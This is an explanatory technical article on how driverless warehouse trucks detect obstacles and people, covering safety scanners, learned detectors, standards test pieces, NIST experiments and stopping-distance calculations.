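# Perception failures in warehouse and industrial autonomous vehicles: obstacle detection, safe stopping and their assurance

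## Industrial vehicles and how they sense what is in front of them

A driverless industrial truck is a powered vehicle that carries or tows goods around a factory, warehouse or yard. Many of these trucks share the floor with people on foot, whose main protection is automatic braking. When a sensor detects something ahead, the vehicle stops before reaching it. The sensor is usually a certified laser scanner, which measures distances and does not distinguish a person's leg from a box. Manufacturers have begun to add cameras and neural networks that can tell a person from a pallet. These newer detectors make different kinds of mistakes, and it is much harder to show that they are reliable enough to control the brakes.

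### The vehicles

The name comes from ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international safety standard known in the trade as ISO 3691-4. The standard covers vehicles that go by a dozen names. It excludes vehicles that run on rails, vehicles that a person steers by remote control, and the additional hazards of driving on public roads.

An AGV (automated guided vehicle) follows a fixed route, often a line or wire on the floor. An AMR (autonomous mobile robot) plans its own route from a map and can steer round an obstacle where an AGV would typically stop and wait. Staff find AGVs easier to understand and the reactions of AMRs less predictable, according to an interviewee at the firm Xscaleo in the market survey *AGV & AMR Robotics 2025* (Andersson, 2025). Even so, buyers are moving towards AMRs. The research firm Interact Analysis expects AGVs' share of mobile-robot revenue to fall from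 about 33% in 2024 to 20% in 2030, as Robotics 24/7 reported in *Mobile robots market outpaces fixed automation with 19% annual growth to 2030*.

Andersson sorts the machines by shape into low carriers that drive under a load and lift it, forklifts, and tow tractors ("tuggers"), with payloads from under 50 kg to over 1,500 kg. One typical low carrier is the MiR600, an AMR from the Danish manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). It weighs 240 kg, carries 600 kg and reaches 2.0 m/s, a slow jog (MiR, 2025). Fully loaded at that speed, it has about 1,700 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as an 80 kg person sprinting. Driverless forklifts and tow tractors travel at broadly similar speeds indoors but are heavier. A counterbalanced forklift needs ballast to keep the load from tipping it forward, so the truck alone commonly weighs a few tonnes. A tow tractor may be fairly small, but several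 tonnes of trailers can push it from behind when it brakes.

A reliable count of all the driverless trucks in service is hard to find. The closest recent figure is for Amazon alone, which had more than a million robots by October 2026, most of them for moving goods, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 that relays an interview with the head of Amazon's robotics business. Another measure is annual sales. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that manufacturers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, 21% more than the year before. That figure includes some delivery robots and probably omits many producers. For the 2024 edition of the same statistics, described in IFR's *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide*, the federation used a sample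 of 298 producers and did not scale the result up to the whole industry.

### How a sensor turns a scene into "something is there"

A safety laser scanner sends out short pulses of infrared light and times the echo. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo after 20 nanoseconds means a surface 3 m away. A rotating mirror sweeps the beam through a single plane, and the scanner compares the distance at each angle with the stored boundary of an area called the protective field. When enough neighbouring beams come back from inside this field, the scanner switches off a signal that the vehicle needs in order to keep driving. On the MiR600, this takes an object at least about 70 mm wide. A cut cable also stops the vehicle, because it interrupts the same signal. A leg, a broom and a crate all have the same effect because the scanner does not identify objects.

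A 3D lidar applies the same timing principle at many heights and produces a cloud of points in space. Typically, software deletes the points that belong to the floor, groups the rest into clusters, and reports any cluster in the vehicle's path that exceeds a minimum size. Each step needs a threshold, and each threshold involves a trade-off. For example, a filter that discards everything below 5 cm as floor also discards a hand lying on the floor. The points also get farther apart with distance. If the layers of beams are one degree apart, the gap between them is about 17 cm at 10 m, and the lidar can miss a thin horizontal object that lies between two layers.

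A depth camera produces an image in which each pixel records a distance. The trade association A3, in *The Future of Warehouses* (2024), lists three techniques that AMRs use alongside lidar: structured light (projecting a known pattern and measuring how surfaces distort it), time of flight, and stereo vision. In stereo vision, software finds the same point in images from two lenses and measures how far it shifts between them. The distance is f × B / d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing of the lenses and d the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 5 cm apart, an object 3 m away shifts by 10 pixels. A one-pixel error in the shift would put the object at 2.7 or 3.3 m, and the distance error grows with the square of the distance. A blank wall may have no points to match, which leaves a hole in the depth image. As with lidar, further software has to identify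 which pixels belong to an obstacle.

A learned detector recognizes people and objects in camera images or point clouds. Its developers do this without writing down what a person looks like, by showing a neural network many thousands of examples in which the people and objects have been marked by hand and adjusting its internal weights until its output agrees with the marks. In operation, the network typically returns a set of boxes, each with a label ("person", "forklift") and a score between 0 and 1. The detector reports only the boxes that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the rest of the system receives no report of a worker who scores 0.4. The score is a product of training, and without further work it is not the probability that somebody is there.

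Engineers have already proposed such networks for safety sensing around fixed machines. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems, describes using neural networks to estimate the separation between workers and robots in a shared cell, as an alternative to the usual fences and light barriers. Sensing from a vehicle is harder because the background changes as the vehicle moves.

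### Where to go, and whether to stop

A driverless truck uses perception for navigation and for safety. Navigation perception helps it choose a route by establishing where the vehicle is, what blocks the aisle and which way round is free. An error here usually causes a delay or a scraped rack. Safety perception is used to decide whether to stop, and an error there can injure someone. Detecting a person and braking is therefore a safety function, meaning a function whose failure immediately raises the risk of injury. The contents list of the first MiR600 manual, from MiR (2021), reflects this division, with route planning, obstacle detection and localization in one chapter and personnel detection and the overspeed cut-out in another.

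The hardware divides in much the same way:

| Part of the MiR600 | What it does | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety laser scanners, at opposite corners | Sweep one plane 200 mm above the floor, all round the robot | Safety, and also navigation |
| Motor encoders | Measure the speed of the wheels | Both |
| Safety PLC (an industrial controller built for safety circuits) | Evaluates the safety signals and triggers the stop | Safety |
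| Power cut-off contactors and spring-applied brakes | Bring the robot to a standstill | Safety |
| Two 3D cameras, facing forward | Pick up obstacles above and below the scanner plane | Navigation |
| Eight proximity sensors, in the corners | Pick up objects close by | Navigation |
| Robot computer | Plans the route and steers round obstacles | Navigation |

The robot's protective field reaches 2,962 mm ahead at full speed and 250 mm at a standstill. If a worker steps out from behind a rack and a leg enters the field, the safety PLC cuts power to the motors and springs clamp the brakes. This protective stop needs no command from the robot computer. The robot starts driving again automatically once the field has been clear for two seconds.

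The scanners' plane passes underneath a beam that sticks out at chest height, so only the cameras can detect it. If they do, the robot computer plans a way round the beam or halts the robot, but that halt relies on ordinary software. In a later edition of the manual, MiR (2023) tells users to inform their staff that the scanners are "the only safety-rated sensors" and that at any other height the cameras and proximity sensors can "potentially detect obstacles".

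The testing body TÜV Rheinland certified 13 safety functions on the MiR600 and its larger counterpart, according to *MiR AMRs receive 13 safety certifications from TÜV Rheinland* (2023) in the trade outlet The Robot Report. Personnel detection is one of them, but camera-based obstacle avoidance is not among the robot's listed safety functions. Personnel detection is limited when the robot docks at most charging stations and pallet racks, where it switches off its protective fields and caps its speed at 0.3 m/s instead. The function also loses its safety rating if the customer edits the scanner configuration.

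Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction for a walking robot in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They gave the robot a lidar-based obstacle stop, which could help, but deliberately left it out of their safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was or whether it was independent of the rest of the system.

### Misses, false stops and performance levels

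A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report a person or obstacle that is present. A false stop is a stop when nothing hazardous was in the path. For example, MiR notes that strong directional light can make the MiR600 detect obstacles that do not exist.

Making a detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false stops. Lowering a learned detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 means it detects a worker who scored 0.4, but the vehicle also brakes for more coat racks and shadows. Frequent false stops can create a safety risk too, because they give a site a reason to shrink the protective fields. MiR lists changes to the scanner configuration among the foreseeable misuses of the robot.

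The standard ISO 13849-1 grades conventional safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, with e the strictest. Each level corresponds to a band of PFHD, the average hourly probability that the function fails in a way that can cause harm. The last column below applies each band to a total of two million operating hours, which is 100 vehicles each running for 20,000 hours, the design life that MiR gives for the MiR600.

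| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected dangerous failures, 100 vehicles over 20,000 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 20 to 200 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 6 to 20 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 6 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 to 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | below 0.2 |

MiR rates personnel detection on the MiR600 at PL d, with 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. For the fleet of 100, that comes to 0.24 expected failures over the robots' lifetime, or about a one-in-five chance of at least one dangerous failure. Such a failure leads to an accident only if someone is in a robot's way before the fault is noticed.

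The MiR600's overspeed cut-out and the monitor that enforces its 0.3 m/s cap have the same probability of dangerous failure per hour, 5.2 × 10⁻⁸. That figure would fit performance level (PL) e, but the cut-out has PL c and the monitor has PL d. Ding and colleagues explain that the level also depends on the circuit's redundancy, the share of its dangerous faults that it detects itself, and its resistance to common-cause failures, in which a single condition defeats two supposedly separate channels at once.

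The hourly figure covers faults, such as a dead laser or a contactor that has welded shut, but not scenes that a working sensor cannot register. The manual that gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for personnel detection also warns that the robot cannot reliably detect forklift forks or empty pallets. A fork that lies below the scanner's plane goes undetected even when every component works as built. This kind of hazard is usually called a functional insufficiency.

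An engineer can describe most of these gaps in a scanner's detection in advance, using the height of the scanning plane and the width of the smallest object it must register. The gaps are harder to define in advance for a learned detector, where they are the main source of risk. The network can give a crouching worker a confidence score of 0.3 even when the processor is working perfectly. How often this happens depends on the lighting and on who passes the vehicle, what they are wearing and their posture, so it can't be predicted from component failure rates.

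Learned detectors are still attractive because they can cover the full height of a person, where the scanner covers one slice near the floor, and could let a truck slow down for a pedestrian but carry on past a pallet. Andersson expects AI-assisted identification to become a selling point for vendors if they can keep the cost down. On the MiR600, such a detector would most naturally run on the robot computer, where it would aid navigation but have no control over the brakes. It is harder to decide when, and on what evidence, a learned detector can be trusted to stop the vehicle.

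## What counts as an obstacle, and what a safety scanner sees

The number of misses counted depends on what the detector was supposed to report. "Obstacle detection" can mean detecting any object in the vehicle's path, detecting a person in its path, confirming that there is clear floor ahead, or detecting the test piece that represents a person in a safety standard. Safety scanners detect the test pieces reliably, which is useful but incomplete evidence that they detect people, and no evidence that they can confirm the floor is clear.

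### Objects, people and free floor

ASTM's *Standard Guide for Set of Objects used with A-UGVs* (2022), which covers the testing of driverless ground vehicles, defines an object as anything in the environment that is not infrastructure. An object becomes an obstacle when it obstructs the vehicle's intended movement, so the same table can be an obstacle to a forklift but not to a low carrier that fits underneath. ISO defines a truck's path as the area swept by the truck, its load and any trailers, so the load also affects what counts as an obstacle.

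ISO 3691-4 also defines "personnel detection means" as a system to detect persons in the path, which suggests more than a safety scanner can do. *Towards Mobile Manipulator Safety Standards*, Marvel and Bostelman's spring 2013 review of the standards for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), noted that people expected such systems to tell humans from other things, although the systems could generally detect only that something had intruded. Passive infrared sensors, which respond to body heat, had no performance standard at the time, so they could not serve as the only protection.

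A scanner can still protect people, because a vehicle that stops for any object as wide as a shin also stops for shins.

ISO defines floor as a level, smooth, prepared surface that supports the weight of a loaded truck. A horizontal scanner cannot detect where that surface is missing. An open pit returns no echo, so the scanner reports its protective field as clear. The edge of a loading dock produces the same signal as an empty aisle.

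### The cylinders that stand for a person

The American standard for driverless trucks is B56.5, most recently published as ANSI's *Safety Standard for Driverless, Automatic Guided Industrial Vehicles* (2024). ASTM's guide describes its three test pieces:

| Test piece | Size | Surface | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright cylinder | 70 mm in diameter, 400 mm tall | Flat black | The leg of a standing person |
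| Horizontal cylinder | 200 mm in diameter, 600 mm long | Flat black | The torso of a person lying down |
| Flat plate | 500 mm square | Polished metal, 88% reflective | Boxes, doors and other flat objects |

Flat black is hard for an optical sensor to detect because it reflects little light. EN 1525, the European standard that ISO 3691-4 replaced, used the same two cylinders. Norcross, Bostelman and Falco (2015) write in *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development* that neither B56.5 nor EN 1525 stated which part of the body each cylinder represented, although one could assume a lower leg and a torso or thigh.

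The 70 mm width is close to what another standard, ISO 13855, requires of sensors that guard fixed robots. Marvel and Bostelman give the diameter of the test cylinder as d = H/15 + 50 mm, where H is the height of the detection zone above the floor. The diameter is 63 mm at a height of 200 mm, which is the height of the MiR600's scanning plane. It is 70 mm at 300 mm and 117 mm at one metre.

For B56.5, testers place the pieces at the vehicle's safe stopping distance, in the centre of the path and at both edges, square to the direction of travel and at 45 degrees. A scanner's response depends mainly on the surface's width in the scanning plane, its distance and how much light it returns. A standing person's legs in work trousers are usually wider than the cylinder and no darker, so a scanner that detects the cylinder should detect them too.

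The evidence is weaker for someone lying down. The horizontal cylinder rises 200 mm above the floor, exactly the height of the MiR600's plane, leaving no margin. If the scanner tilted upwards by half a degree, its plane would be 26 mm higher at a distance of 3 m and would pass over the cylinder, although the thickness of the beam would help a little. An outstretched arm is only about 100 mm thick, so if it points towards the vehicle, the scanner registers nothing until its field reaches the shoulder or the head.

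B56.5 has no test piece for a crouching person. When a worker crouches to reach a bottom shelf, the scanner's plane still meets the shins and the vehicle brakes. But the scanner measures the distance to the shins, and the worker's head may be half a metre closer. The MiR600's field shrinks to 250 mm at a standstill, so the robot could begin to move while the worker's head was already beside its load.

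Marvel and Bostelman called for test pieces with standing, bending and kneeling profiles, and for devices that imitate body heat, exhaled carbon dioxide and sound. *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles* (Bostelman, Hong and Eastman, 2014) reported that the B56.5 committee was considering a human-shaped test piece a year later. ASTM's 2022 guide still lists only the two cylinders and the plate.

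The cylinders provide almost no evidence of how well a learned detector detects people. A network that recognizes people should ignore a black tube, and even if it reported one, we would learn nothing about how it responds to a kneeling worker in a hooded jacket.

### The NIST experiments, 2010 to 2012

*Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* (Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a series of experiments in which NIST tried out the test pieces on a real vehicle. In the 2010 tests, the AGV and the test piece both stood still, and the researchers judged by eye whether the piece was visible in the 3D sensor data. That year, the B56.5 committee accepted NIST's proposals for a new test piece, specified coatings and requirements for non-contact sensors.

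In 2011 and 2012 the researchers ran tests in which both the vehicle and the test pieces moved, to see what happens when something enters the path too late for the vehicle to stop. B56.5 treated this case as an exception. They mounted a safety scanner 10 cm above the floor and gave it a stop zone 2 m long and 0.8 m wide. When the AGV ran over a switch, a winch pulled a sled carrying a test piece across the zone. A laser measuring system, accurate to 0.25 mm, tracked the true positions of the AGV and the sled.

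The researchers calculated positions from the AGV's own navigation and scanner data, and these differed from the true positions by 0.5 m on average. That is a quarter of the stop zone's length, so they could not tell whether a test piece was inside the zone when the scanner detected it. Noise in the scanner data could also shift the result by up to 250 mm either way, depending on which point the software took as the front of the object. The 0.5 m average combines navigation and sensing errors, so it does not mean that the scanner's protective field was wrong by that amount.

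The researchers then replaced the onboard data with a simpler method that any manufacturer could copy. They taped a printed grid to the floor, filmed it from the ceiling, and pushed the upright cylinder into the path on a small cart. A light beam along the edge of the stop zone recorded when the cylinder entered. The scanner was designed to detect this kind of object at this height, and it usually responded within a few hundredths of a second of the beam. In that time, the AGV moved at most 5 cm at 1 m/s.

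The AGV repeatedly stopped and started as it approached the stationary polished plate. Spikes in the scanner data made the plate appear much closer than it was, and the vehicle set off again whenever they disappeared. Sensor and AGV companies told NIST that they knew of the problem. Strong reflections can blind the scanner, and the standards for such sensors require it to shut down when that happens. The companies advised angling the scanner or dulling the surface. The failure was in the safe direction, but a sheet of polished steel could hold up traffic in an aisle.

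NIST also hung objects above the scanner's plane: a black plate, the upper part of a ladder and a mock forklift tine (one prong of the fork). A second scanner, mounted to sweep a vertical plane, detected all three, and the AGV stopped before touching them. The vertical scanner also stopped the AGV for a mannequin that the researchers pushed knee first into the stop zone. However, this scanner detected the plate only because the researchers had placed the plate in line with it. A drawing of the AGV with four flat scanning planes, two of them vertical, shows large regions that no plane covers.

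### Over, under and past the plane

ASTM surveyed manufacturers, users and researchers to find the objects that vehicles most commonly have to detect and avoid. The table compares object dimensions from ASTM's guide with the scanner heights on two vehicles, 200 mm on the MiR600 and 100 mm on NIST's AGV.

| Object | Plane at 200 mm | Plane at 100 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden pallet, 120 mm high | Passes over it | Meets a long timber from one side, 40 mm timber ends from the other |
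| Table, 970 mm high | Meets only the legs | Meets only the legs |
| Office chair, seat at least 365 mm up | Meets the centre post | Meets the post or the wheeled base |
| Fork tine, 50 mm thick, on the floor | Passes over it | Passes over it |
| The same tine, raised to 500 mm | Passes under it | Passes under it |
| Cable cover, 11 mm high | Passes over it | Passes over it |

Lowering the scanner brings the pallet only partly into view, because the ends of the timbers are narrower than the roughly 70 mm that the MiR600's scanners need to detect an object. Table legs and chair posts are usually too narrow as well.

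Raised forks are dangerous because they can make the scanner overestimate the distance to a forklift. The scan plane passes under the tines and meets the wheels or the body behind them. ASTM's tines are 1.1 m long, so the nearest part of the forklift can be more than a metre closer than the scanner's reading. A person carrying a long pipe at waist height creates the same error. Marvel and Bostelman found that neither the AGV standard nor the robot standards covered people carrying large loads into a vehicle's path. They suggested treating the load as an extension of the person.

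B56.5 requires detection across the whole outline of the vehicle, including its equipment and payload, but Marvel and Bostelman note that the vehicle has to detect only the standard test pieces there. A truck could meet that requirement and still hit the edge of a table top 25 mm thick.

Hoses, dropped tools and hands are below the scanner's plane. ASTM's set of test objects includes a cable cover but no loose cable, because leaving a cable across a vehicle's route is unsafe practice. Leaving it out is reasonable for a repeatable test, but a vehicle on a real site will still meet loose cables. ASTM's survey had also identified steps and stairs, but ASTM left them out, partly because of their cost.

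The set has no steps, so it doesn't include a drop. Marvel and Bostelman call trenches and inward-facing edges "negative obstacles" and note that they are a regular concern for off-road vehicles and would endanger AGVs in the same way. To detect one, a sensor has to look down at the floor and stop the vehicle when the expected echo is missing, which is the opposite of a safety scanner's rule. The echo can also be missing because the floor is wet or very dark, which causes false stops. Sites can avoid part of the problem with barriers and restricted routes, and ISO 3691-4 has an annex on preparing the areas where trucks operate.

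A scanner can miss glass even when the glass is at the right height. A clean pane reflects only about 8% of the light that strikes it head-on, and it reflects that light in one direction, like a mirror. If the pane is at an angle to the beam, the scanner may receive no echo from it and measure the wall behind it instead. Stretch wrap, the plastic film around palletized goods, is shiny and partly transparent. The cartons underneath normally return enough light to be detected, but a loose tail of film may not. The test surfaces in B56.5 include black ones and a polished one, but none that light passes through.

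### Filling the gaps with 3D sensors

One remedy is to add sensors that cover a volume. In NIST's tests, a flash lidar (which captures a whole depth image at once) and a Kinect (a cheap depth camera made for video games) both detected the hanging black plate while the AGV was moving at 1 m/s. The researchers recorded the data without connecting the sensors to the vehicle's controls. Neither sensor had a wide enough view to cover the AGV's whole outline, and neither was safety-rated.

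Commercial vehicles now combine both kinds of sensor. Seegrid (2025), an American manufacturer, says its driverless lift trucks use 2D and 3D lidar to check a volume around the truck and its payload along the whole route. Another 3D lidar scans the path and the spot where the truck will set down a pallet. The company says the system exceeds B56.5 but gives no detection rates. The standard's test pieces include no hanging objects, so this claim doesn't show how well the system detects them.

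Thin horizontal objects remain difficult to detect even with three-dimensional sensing. Hedenberg and Åstrand (2008), in *A Trinocular Stereo System for Detection of Thin Horizontal Structures*, give cables and forks as industrial examples. When a stereo camera's two lenses are side by side, a horizontal cable shifts along its own length between the two images. Each piece of the cable looks like the next, so the software cannot tell which pieces match. A third lens above or below the other two solves this because the cable then also shifts vertically.

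If a vehicle with more complete sensing reacts to everything in a volume, down to floor level, it will also stop for scraps of paper, packing straps and plastic film. To keep it moving, the designer has to let it ignore some of what it detects, which requires some information about what each object is.

### Deciding what to drive over

In *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments*, Shih, Mei and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan and General Motors worked on this problem in the first half metre around an AMR. Their table of responses says the robot should stop for any part of a human body, stop for or steer round large tools, and drive over small debris such as washers and paper, with 50 mm as the line between small and large. They built three detectors that give the robot progressively more information, using hardware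 that cost $207 for the first two and $257 for the third.

The simplest system projects a red laser line onto the floor beside the robot and films it at 50 frames per second. Software isolates the red pixels, corrects the perspective, averages three frames to suppress noise, and raises an alarm if the line has a gap wider than about 5 mm. In laboratory lighting, it detected every medium and large object, including human body parts, at four orientations. It missed some rubber bands and narrow zip ties, mostly at the far end of the line, in fewer than 5% of trials. Like a safety scanner, it detects objects without identifying them.

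The next detector uses the same parts to estimate height. The laser sits 20 cm above the floor and points down at an angle, so an object intercepts the beam before it reaches the floor. In the study's setup, a beam that would reach the floor 50 cm away hits a 5 cm tall object at 37.5 cm. This shifts the laser line in the image from the camera, which is mounted higher than the laser, and the software converts the shift into a height. The root-mean-square error over seven objects was 17.8 mm.

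Shih and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the system is not accurate enough to separate the height categories, although they consider it so. Two of the seven objects, a box and an aluminium bar, were 40 mm high, but the system measured them at 63 and 59 mm, which put them on the wrong side of the 50 mm line. These errors were in the safe direction, since the robot would have stopped needlessly. The harder problem is that a hand lying flat is about 30 mm thick, so even a perfect height measurement would class it as debris. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot reliably distinguish a hand from a small tool of similar height.

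The third detector is a neural network that labels objects in camera images. No public set of suitable images existed, so the team photographed 70 items from eight angles and in five kinds of lighting, cut them out, and pasted them onto pictures of factory floors. They used 3,500 of the resulting 5,000 artificial images for training and the rest for validation and testing. The network scored 100% on mean average precision, a measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. A reported box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half.

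That score covers only images made by the same cut-and-paste process as the training images. Recall, the share of objects present that the network found, ranged from 92% for bolts to 82% for markers. The results table covers ten classes of tools, fasteners and other small items, but no body parts. The researchers show a picture in which the network correctly labels a human foot, but they give no detection rate for feet or hands. They also say that poor light affects the network and that it recognizes only the classes in its training data.

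The table of responses shows the risk of letting labels control the vehicle. One row lists gloves among the small objects that the robot may drive over, although the response in another row is a stop or a detour. If the network labelled a gloved hand as a glove, the robot could be allowed to continue. A robot using only the laser line would stop for either.

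## The safe stop, from detection to standstill

A stop begins when the truck detects a hand or a shin. A signal then has to reach the brakes, the brakes have to absorb the vehicle's energy, and the control system needs a rule for when the truck may move again. Each step takes time, and the truck travels at full speed for the first part of that time.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a truck is driving down an aisle at 2.0 m/s when a worker's leg enters its protective field. The scanner completes a sweep every 40 ms. A speck of dust can produce a single echo, so the scanner waits for a second sweep to confirm the first, and up to 80 ms pass before it switches off its signal. The safety controller reads its inputs in a repeating cycle and may need another 30 ms to register the change. The contactors take 20 ms to open, and the brake springs take 70 ms to clamp. The truck may therefore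 take up to 200 ms to start slowing after the leg enters the field. These are round figures for illustration, but realistic for this type of equipment.

A fault in any link prevents the stop, so the failure rates of the links add up. Ding and colleagues divide the chain into detection, evaluation and reaction, and cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop on a fixed machine. Its stop button contributes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, its safety controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ and its two contactors 1.45 × 10⁻⁹, for a total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, well within PL e. However, two subsystems that each fit PL d can together fit only PL c. If each has 6 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, a stop that needs both has a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

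A radio link adds a delay that varies with the state of the connection. In the Siemens engineers' test cell, a stop command normally crossed the wireless network in 30 to 39 ms. If messages stop arriving, the receiver waits up to 192 ms before it treats the silence as a stop command. A designer has to plan for the longer delay because a person may step into the path just as the link fails. The extra time adds about 0.3 m to the stopping distance of a truck moving at 2.0 m/s.

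### Protective stops, emergency stops and stop categories

ISO defines a protective stop as a safety-related stop function that a protective device initiates, whereas an emergency stop begins when a person presses a button. Both may open the same contactors, but the emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger. If a bystander needs one second to react and reach the button, a truck at 2.0 m/s travels 2 m before the stopping sequence begins. Safety standards therefore treat the emergency stop as a backup to other protection.

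IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

| Stop category | What the control system does | Power to the drives at standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power immediately | Off |
| 1 | Brakes the machine under control, then cuts the power | Off |
| 2 | Brakes the machine under control and holds it still | On |

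Stop category numbers do not rank stops by safety or stopping distance. Category 0 is the easiest to prove reliable because it does not rely on the drives, but without a mechanical brake the vehicle coasts. The AGV in NIST's 2011 and 2012 experiments had no mechanical brake. When Bostelman and colleagues pushed a test piece into its path at 1 m/s, the deceleration distance averaged 0.72 m with the drives cut and 0.23 m with controlled braking.

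The advantage shrank at the higher test speed, which the paper gives inconsistently as 1.2 and 2 m/s. At that speed, the averages were 0.71 and 0.56 m, and the AGV briefly held its speed before slowing. The researchers suspected either a mechanical lag or control software that delayed braking because it calculated there was still room.

Most trucks have brakes that springs apply and electricity holds open, so they don't coast when they lose power. B56.5 requires an emergency brake that sets mechanically and needs power or an outside force to release, so a dead battery also stops the truck. Controlled braking can be shorter and gentler, but it depends on working drives, so designers usually add a timer or a deceleration monitor that cuts the power if the truck is not slowing as planned.

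### How far the truck travels

The truck, moving at speed v, travels v × t during the reaction time t, then v² / 2a while braking at deceleration a. At 2.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², these distances are 0.4 m and 1.33 m. The truck therefore stops after 1.73 m and 1.53 s.

That is enough for a person who is standing still. A person walking towards the truck covers another 2.45 m in the same time, at the walking speed of 1.6 m/s that ISO 13855 prescribes. To avoid contact, the two would have to be 4.19 m apart when the scanner detected the person.

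| Truck speed | Reaction time | Truck travels | Time to standstill | Person walks | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 0.20 s | 1.73 m | 1.53 s | 2.45 m | 4.19 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.28 s | 1.89 m | 1.61 s | 2.58 m | 4.47 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.20 s | 0.53 m | 0.87 s | 1.39 m | 1.92 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.28 s | 0.61 m | 0.95 s | 1.51 m | 2.13 m |

A scanner takes an extra 80 ms to respond if it waits for two more sweeps to rule out dust. A camera taking 25 images a second adds the same delay if its software must detect the person in two more images. In that time, the truck, moving at 2.0 m/s, travels another 0.16 m and the person another 0.13 m. Slowing the truck to 1.0 m/s has a much larger effect, reducing the separation needed by more than half, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

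The MiR600's field, for example, is 2.96 m long at full speed. A truck with that field and the brakes assumed here would stop 1.2 m short of a stationary person. If the person were instead walking towards it at 1.6 m/s and didn't stop, the truck would still be moving at about 0.9 m/s when they met. Most people would stop or step aside, but someone walking backwards while pulling a pallet jack might not.

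### Fields that change with speed and load

At 0.3 m/s, the same truck stops in 0.09 m. A fixed field of 1.73 m would make it halt for every rack and wall it approached, so scanners store several fields and the safety controller selects one based on the measured speed. Each field must be long enough for the highest speed in its band, with a margin for measurement error. The controller switches to the longer field before the truck accelerates and returns to the shorter one only after the truck has slowed. In a bend, the field must also cover the area the truck's corners will sweep.

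The speed measurement is therefore part of the safety function. If an encoder reported 1.0 m/s while the truck was doing 2.0 m/s, the controller could select a field only 0.53 m long. The truck would travel 0.4 m of that distance before the brakes began to slow it, and would hit a stationary person at 1.9 m/s.

Load changes the calculation too. If the brakes supply a fixed force, doubling the truck's total mass halves its deceleration. A drop from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s² lengthens the braking distance from 2.0 m/s from 1.33 to 2.67 m. A designer can size every field for the heaviest load and accept needless stops when the truck is empty, or select the field by measured load, which requires a load sensor as reliable as the encoder. An overhanging pallet also moves the point of contact forward, so the designer has to measure the distance from the front of the load. Trailers lengthen the stop, but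 ISO 3691-4 contains no safety requirements for them.

### Muting

A truck must be able to slide its forks into a pallet without its protective function stopping it. Muting allows this by automatically suspending the function for a limited time, in a situation the designer planned for. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a draft standard on equipment that detects people, lists muting and the automatic selection of detection zones as optional functions in its table of contents.

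Muting a scanner's field to prevent stops for pallets also removes the protection for people, so the standard limits the truck's speed while the field is muted. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* reproduces the rule for areas with more than 500 mm of clearance ahead of the truck and on both sides. The truck may travel there at its rated speed while person detection is active. If detection is muted, the truck may not exceed 0.3 m/s, and the site must treat the area as an "operating hazard zone", with floor markings or extra warnings.

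At 0.3 m/s the truck takes 1.7 seconds to cross 500 mm, which gives an alert person time to step away, and it has about 2% of the kinetic energy it has at 2.0 m/s. The low speed helps less when someone has a foot under the load or their back against a rack, because the drives keep pushing after contact unless a bumper or another device stops them.

### What the standards require of the whole stop

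Before 2020, European manufacturers worked to EN 1525, whose clause on detecting people required a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. According to TÜV Rheinland, the clause set no reliability grade for the detection, and the standard set none for the braking system. A truck with a good sensor could satisfy the clause and still hit a person if the detection field was too short for the truck's speed or the brakes were too weak for its load.

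ISO 3691-4 replaced the requirement for a signal with a requirement that the truck stop before its rigid parts, or those of its load, touch a stationary person. An assessor therefore has to examine the whole chain from detection to standstill, including the brakes. The standard's list of 27 safety functions requires PL d for both person detection and control of the braking system, and PL b for control of the parking brake. These grades apply to the control circuits and do not cover how well the wheels grip a dusty or wet floor, so the stopping distance also needs a physical test.

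The word "stationary" leaves a large gap because, as TÜV Rheinland points out, the standard does not cover people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path. In the worked example, a manufacturer has to account for the 1.73 m the truck travels but not the 2.45 m the person walks.

B56.5 has a similar exception. In the wording that Bostelman and colleagues quote, the braking system "cannot be expected to function as designed should an object suddenly appear" within the stopping distance. The standard's examples are an object falling from above and a pedestrian stepping out at the last instant.

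The exception is reasonable because no moving truck can stop instantly, and without it a truck could conform only by crawling. But it also covers a foreseeable event, a worker stepping out from the end of a rack. If a worker steps out 1 m ahead of the truck in the example and freezes, the truck hits them at about 1.5 m/s. If the truck were travelling at 1.0 m/s, it would stop with nearly half a metre to spare. The exception applies whether or not a site slows its trucks at blind corners.

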